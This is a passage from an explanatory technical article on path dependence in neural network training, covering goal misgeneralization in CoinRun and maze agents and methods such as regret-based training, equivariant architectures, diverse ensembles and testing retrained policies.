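As evidence for low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which a network seems to memorize examples of arithmetic for a long time and then learns the exact rule. But arithmetic has a single correct rule, so this doesn't show what happens when several rules fit the training data equally well. He also cited experiments by Mingard and colleagues, which address that case directly.

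### Does training pick the most probable solution?

Imagine drawing a network's weights at random, over and over, and keeping only the networks that get every training example right. Some ways of labeling the test images would turn up much more often than others among the networks that remain. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a function $f$ given the training set $S$ is

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

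where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce $f$, and $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit the training set. Mingard and colleagues compared this with the probability that ordinary training ends at $f$.

For 100 test images with two possible labels, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both random sampling and SGD, and each function's two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Randomly sampled networks made 1.61 mistakes on average, compared with 1.88 for trained ones. The results were similar for several other training algorithms and for clothing photographs and film reviews, but all the experiments used small networks and only two classes. Mingard and colleagues could not draw enough random networks to measure $P_B$ directly, so they approximated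 it with a formula that becomes exact as networks get infinitely wide.

They conclude that the architecture, not the training algorithm, is the main reason that networks find simple solutions. A simple rule is more probable because it constrains fewer weights. For example, each point in a cube with sides of length 1 can represent a setting of three weights. A rule that works whenever one weight is within 0.01 of a certain value fills 2% of the cube. A rule that needs two weights to be that precise fills only 0.04%, so a random point is 50 times as likely to give the first rule.

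The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* applies this reasoning to RL. It suggests that the CoinRun agents learned to go to the end of the level because that takes fewer weights to represent than going to the coin. The post has no experiments to support this guess, and a commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, doubt that training real networks is equivalent to random sampling. They endorse the weaker claim that the chance of training ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's size, but that training doesn't sample fairly within the region. They estimate that random weights would have about a 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a very small language model. Nobody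 could therefore draw weights at random to check whether training a language model is equivalent to random sampling.

The training algorithm can also change which solution is easiest to reach. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained small networks to separate two classes of points. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while the Adam algorithm produced a curved one closer to the best possible boundary.

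### When training forgets its starting point

Where a training run starts can affect the final network, which would not happen if training worked like random sampling. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied the initial weights of CIFAR-10 image classifiers by different factors and averaged the final test accuracy over ten seeds for each factor. With SGD, a batch size of 128 and a low learning rate, the average ranged from 85.0% to 58.6%, although the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed these results.

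Das and colleagues propose that for SGD, forgetting depends on the quantity

$$\mathcal{T} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2,$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\eta_k$ the learning rate at update $k$. For a fixed number of passes, a larger batch also means fewer updates, so $\mathcal{T}$ is proportional to $\eta^2/b^2$. Their results follow this closely:

| Batch size | Learning rate | $\mathcal{T}$ (relative) | Range of average accuracy (points) |
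|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 1 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 100 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 156 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 4.5 |

The range was only 4.3 points with Adam at a batch size of 128, even at the lowest learning rate, and zero with a well-tuned SGD recipe. So the same architecture can show high or low path dependence, depending on the rest of the recipe.

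The experiment varied the size of the initial weights, which a developer chooses, rather than the seed. It also measured only in-distribution accuracy. Even if the size of the initial weights has no effect on the trained network, the same recipe can produce networks from different seeds that behave differently off-distribution.

### A known distribution and an unknown run

The dispute combines two separate questions. One is whether a fixed preference among solutions, such as their share of the possible weights, determines how often training finds each one. The other is how much the runs differ. Suppose training worked like random sampling, and the color rule and the shape rule filled equally large parts of the space of weights. About half of all runs would follow color and half shape. No accident early in training would be needed to explain the split, and it would still be impossible to predict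 better than chance which rule the next run would follow.

Mingard and colleagues' result leaves the same uncertainty. In the earlier example with five difficult images, each wrong in 38% of runs, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible patterns of mistakes. The most common pattern, no mistakes, would occur in only about 9% of runs, so a researcher could know every probability exactly and still be wrong about most individual runs. Two runs would agree on all five images only about 4% of the time.

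Strong path dependence doesn't guarantee variety either. In Geodesic's model, early successes reinforce themselves, but if one action starts far ahead, nearly every run ends up with it. A commenter on the post by Hebbar and Hubinger said that nearly every seed might lead to the same result, with exceptions as rare as one in $10^{15}$, while a simple deliberate change early in training could reliably produce one of the exceptions. In the commenter's example, a small network was trained with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps, and the penalty still visibly affected the boundary between classes at least 5,000 steps after it was removed. Repeating a recipe with new seeds would never reveal this sensitivity.

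Runs do often differ, as with the color and shape agents and the skills that only some language models learn. Another commenter expected path dependence to matter most in RL, where a model's behavior affects its own training data. When asked about this kind of learning during his talk, Hubinger thought it would basically not change his analysis. The three-action model supports the commenter, because a lucky first success in that model changes what the policy tries next. Mingard and colleagues' comparison can't resolve this disagreement, because every network in it learned from a fixed set of examples.

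## Ways to narrow the differences between runs

If a developer can't predict which rule the next run will learn, they can change the training recipe so that fewer rules earn a near-maximal score, but the remaining rules may all be wrong. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, for example, consistently ran past the coin across ten seeds. Early stopping can limit overtraining, and the corrected BERT recipe can limit failed runs, but neither adds information about which rule the developer wants.

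### Training levels that separate the rules

When the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, "go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same reward. To separate the two rules, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in 0 to 20% of the training levels, then tested them on levels where it was always placed randomly. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often an agent missed the coin and ran to the end. Higher percentages reduced it further.

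An agent that ignores the coin in *CoinRun* still often gets it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent that got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. By these figures, a policy that ignores the coin misses it in roughly 40% of levels with random coins. When such levels make up 2% of training, the policy loses less than 1% of the available reward, but this was enough to change what most agents learned.

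The extra levels don't always have to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. A maze task with cheese in the upper right corner required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

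Placing the coin at random in the training levels separates its position from its appearance, but separates no other features. Suppose the coin is the only yellow object, the only round one and the only one at the right-hand end. An agent could go to whatever has one, two or all three of these features, so there are seven possible rules. Moving the coin around rules out the four that involve position. The other three ("yellow", "round" and "yellow and round") still earn equal reward, and a developer will add yellow squares to the training levels only after realizing that an object might have the coin's color without its shape.

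### Searching for the separating levels

A training program can do part of this search itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the policy gets there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the level and $V$ the expected return. Ordinary training averages over levels, so failing in a few rare ones costs little. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy whose regret in its worst level is as small as possible.

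If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any level, and so under any mixture of levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal and gets no reward in some solvable level has a large regret there, so it no longer counts as near-optimal, however rare such levels are in training.

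The program stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them more often. In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the levels had it elsewhere, while ordinary training needed 10%. The most flexible version also edits stored levels to make similar ones. When given the exact best return for each level, it performed well in all three test environments at every nonzero share of these rare levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

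In most real tasks, the best return can't be calculated exactly. When the program had to estimate it from the agent's past scores, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment, where the agent collects keys to open chests.

Regret-based training needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and a way to produce those levels, but the developer doesn't have to name the wrong goal. When no training level separated the two goals, the search succeeded only if its edits could create a level that did. For example, a maze generator that draws only yellow lines would never produce a level that separates color from shape.

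### Built-in symmetry

A developer can also choose an architecture that can't represent some of the unwanted rules. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) did this for a simulated task of pushing a block into position. A planner chose the actions using a network trained to predict their results, so this was not an RL policy.

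The network was equivariant: rotating its input by $g$ rotates its output in the same way, $F(gx) = gF(x)$. If the physics has the same symmetry, the correct answer $y$ also rotates to $gy$. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so the prediction error is

$$\|F(gx) - gy\| = \|g(F(x) - y)\| = \|F(x) - y\|.$$

The error is the same at every orientation, even if training covered only a narrow range. This follows from the architecture, not the learned weights, so it holds for every seed.

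Wang trained five networks of this kind and five larger plain ones on a limited range of orientations. The table shows how much the error in the block's final angle grew at orientations outside that range.

| Network | Extra error in each run (degrees) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | −3.8, −1.0, −0.3, −0.1, 0.3 | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| Plain | 4.5, 7.1, 10.3, 10.7, 15.2 | 9.6 | 4.0 |

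Every symmetric network did better than every plain one. If the architecture made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 252. The symmetric runs also varied less, but with five runs of each kind, the evidence for that is borderline.

The symmetry makes errors uniform, but it doesn't make them small. In a three-dimensional version of the prediction task, the symmetric network's error was about 0.43 on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The planner has to be symmetric too. With a planner that wasn't, rotating a single task could change the symmetric network's result by as much as 34 degrees, although the average change was close to zero.

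Training a plain network on rotated copies of the data gives much of the same benefit as building in exact symmetry. *Exact SO(3)-Equivariant Isotropic Kernels for Rotation-Robust Neural Dynamics* (2026) compares the two approaches over three seeds each. On rotated tests, the one-step errors of networks trained on rotated data were 0.1–0.3% higher than those of exactly symmetric networks. Exact symmetry adds a guarantee for every orientation. Both approaches require the developer to know that rotation shouldn't matter.

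Building in rotational symmetry helps some robots. In *EquiVLA* (2026), a standard robot model succeeded 83.4% of the time in scenes at the usual angle, 25.0% of the time after a rotation of 10 degrees, and almost never after 25 degrees. Versions with built-in rotational symmetry lost accuracy more slowly as the angle increased. But rotating a maze changes neither the color nor the shape of the objects in it, so a maze agent with this symmetry could still follow either one, and Other-Play has the same limit.

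### Training models to differ

Instead of removing rules in advance, Teney and colleagues bring several of them into the open by training models together and pushing them toward different features. They compare the models' input gradients $\nabla_x f$, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input, and add a penalty for every pair of models,

$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x), \nabla_x f_2(x)\big),$$

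which is 1 when both models respond to exactly the same changes and 0 when their gradients are perpendicular. Without the second penalty, which favors features that vary in natural images, the models relied on one or a few isolated pixels.

They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four was enough to give the correct answer. Each test set kept one picture informative and randomized the other three. For each test set, the table compares one ordinary model with the best of eight diverse models, after each model was trained further on the parts of the image it relied on most.

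| Informative picture | Ordinary training | Best of eight diverse models | Trained for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Ordinary training learned the digit, the easiest of the four, and did no better than chance on the other three. Other rules were also near-optimal, but this training recipe almost never found them, so retraining with new seeds would have falsely suggested that the data allowed only one rule.

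A standard classifier detecting tumors in tissue images from new hospitals was right 68.4% of the time, while the best of 12 diverse models averaged 81.6%. Having 12 tries doesn't explain the gain alone, because the standard classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points between seeds. But the method deliberately widens the differences between models, and some of the diverse models did worse than the standard one, so someone still has to pick the right model.

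### Acting before the ambiguity is settled

An agent may not have to pick a single rule in advance. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robot that has to find the otter enclosure in an unfamiliar zoo to feed the otters. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map, which works every time in the zoos it trained in. RL teaches it to rely on the map, because that earns more reward in every training zoo. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would work more often.

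They describe the agent's situation as an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). Many possible environments $M$ fit the training experience $D$, and the agent can't observe which one it is in. Its expected return at test time is the average over all of them:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

The policy that maximizes average return across environments may not be optimal in any one of them. For example, it may have an agent look through windows even though every zoo has an accurate map.

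An agent that commits to one hypothesis can keep making the same mistake, as a guessing game illustrates. The agent has to name the object in a picture, loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. If the evidence supports three labels with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, an agent that always guesses the most likely label is stuck forever in 40% of cases. An agent that tries the labels from most to least likely loses $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$ points on average.

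An agent without memory can't rule out labels it has already tried, but it can guess at random. If it names label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, it makes $1/\pi(y) - 1$ wrong guesses on average when $y$ is correct. The overall average is lowest when $\pi(y) \propto \sqrt{p(y)}$, which here gives probabilities of 47%, 33% and 19% and an average loss of about 1.7 points. Standard RL doesn't learn to guess this way, because the agent can memorize the training pictures and name each one correctly on the first try.

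For larger problems, Ghosh and colleagues approximate the possible environments with an ensemble called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels, and penalizes each for differing from the combined policy

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \max_i \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

Taking the maximum gives an action that only a few policies favor more probability than averaging would. If three policies go left with probability 90% and the fourth goes right with probability 90%, the average policy goes right 30% of the time and LEEP's policy goes right 50% of the time.

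The LEEP experiments used 200 training levels in each of four Procgen games, with five seeds. LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games, and in the fourth it matched PPO's score with less variance between seeds. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but not as well as LEEP.

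The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so these results don't cover a choice like the one between the gem and the line. An ensemble can hedge only between rules its members have learned. If all four policies follow color, they will all choose the gem, just as reward-model ensembles keep the errors all their members share.

Armstrong and colleagues tried hedging in CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm. The algorithm used unlabeled images from 50 test levels to construct two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. An agent that maximized the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person chose between the two by looking at a pair of images, an agent trained on the chosen reward got the coin in 71.70%. With 50,000 test levels, measurement noise is about 0.2 percentage points, but each type of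 agent has a single score, so the results don't show how much scores vary between seeds. The method also needed images from the new conditions before the agent had to act in them.

### Choosing among finished runs

A developer with several finished runs can test them all and keep the best. The gain depends on how strongly the test score correlates, across runs, with the behavior that matters. If that correlation is $r$ and both quantities follow a bell curve, the run with the best test score out of five should be about $1.16r$ standard deviations better than average in that behavior. For nearly every pair of image collections that Jordan compared, $r$ was below 0.1, so choosing a run by its accuracy on one collection would improve accuracy on the other by less than 0.12 standard deviations.

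Measurement noise reduces the gain from picking the best run, even when the developer tests the right behavior. Suppose true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, and each run is tested on 100 attempts. At a success rate of about 50%, testing adds noise with a standard deviation of another 5 points. On average, the top scorer of five runs will appear to be 8.2 points above average but will be only 4.1 points better. With 20 attempts per run, the apparent lead grows to 14 points and the real one shrinks to 2.4. The developer needs to test the chosen run again to know how good it is.

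With some training recipes, the choice of seed makes little difference. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, two seeds of one robot recipe scored 98 out of 150 (65%) and 32 out of 50 (64%). Results from another recipe, Diffusion Policy, varied much more between seeds. In one comparison, both seeds usually missed the ball with their first grasp, but one recovered and reached it in 7 of 10 attempts, while the other did so in 2 of 20.

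The tumor results of Teney and colleagues depend on the developer always picking the best model. The best model for one set of new hospitals was typically not the best for another, so the developer needed labeled images from the hospitals where the model would be used. Accuracy on fewer than 1,000 images had a 99.87% correlation with accuracy on the full test. This sample was large enough because the models differed so much. At 80% accuracy, 1,000 images can leave noise of up to 1.3 points, which is far too much to rank ordinary runs that differ by 0.1 points.

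### Testing the system that will be used

A stress test measures one trained policy, and retraining produces a different policy that the test didn't cover. Suppose 10% of a recipe's runs produce policies that behave badly. A developer tests the first policy, finds it good, and then replaces it every month with a retrained one that hasn't been tested. Over a year, the chance that at least one of the 12 replacements is bad is 72%.

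Testing every policy and discarding those that fail removes some members of the near-optimal set after training. If a share $q$ of runs are bad and the test catches a share $c$ of them without rejecting any good ones, the share of bad runs among those that pass is

$$\frac{q(1-c)}{1-qc}.$$

With $q = 10\%$ and $c = 80\%$, this is 2.2%. If the bad behavior appears only under conditions that the test leaves out, $c$ is zero and the share stays at 10%.

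A test can rule out one explanation of an agent's behavior and still leave several others. Tests with randomly placed coins showed that the CoinRun agent ignored the coin, but it might have been heading right or toward the wall at the end of the level. In ordinary levels the wall is solid and both rules lead the agent to the same spot, so more tests there could not have separated them. Langosco and colleagues separated them by building levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 attempts that reached the wall, the agent kept going right and passed through it. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall.
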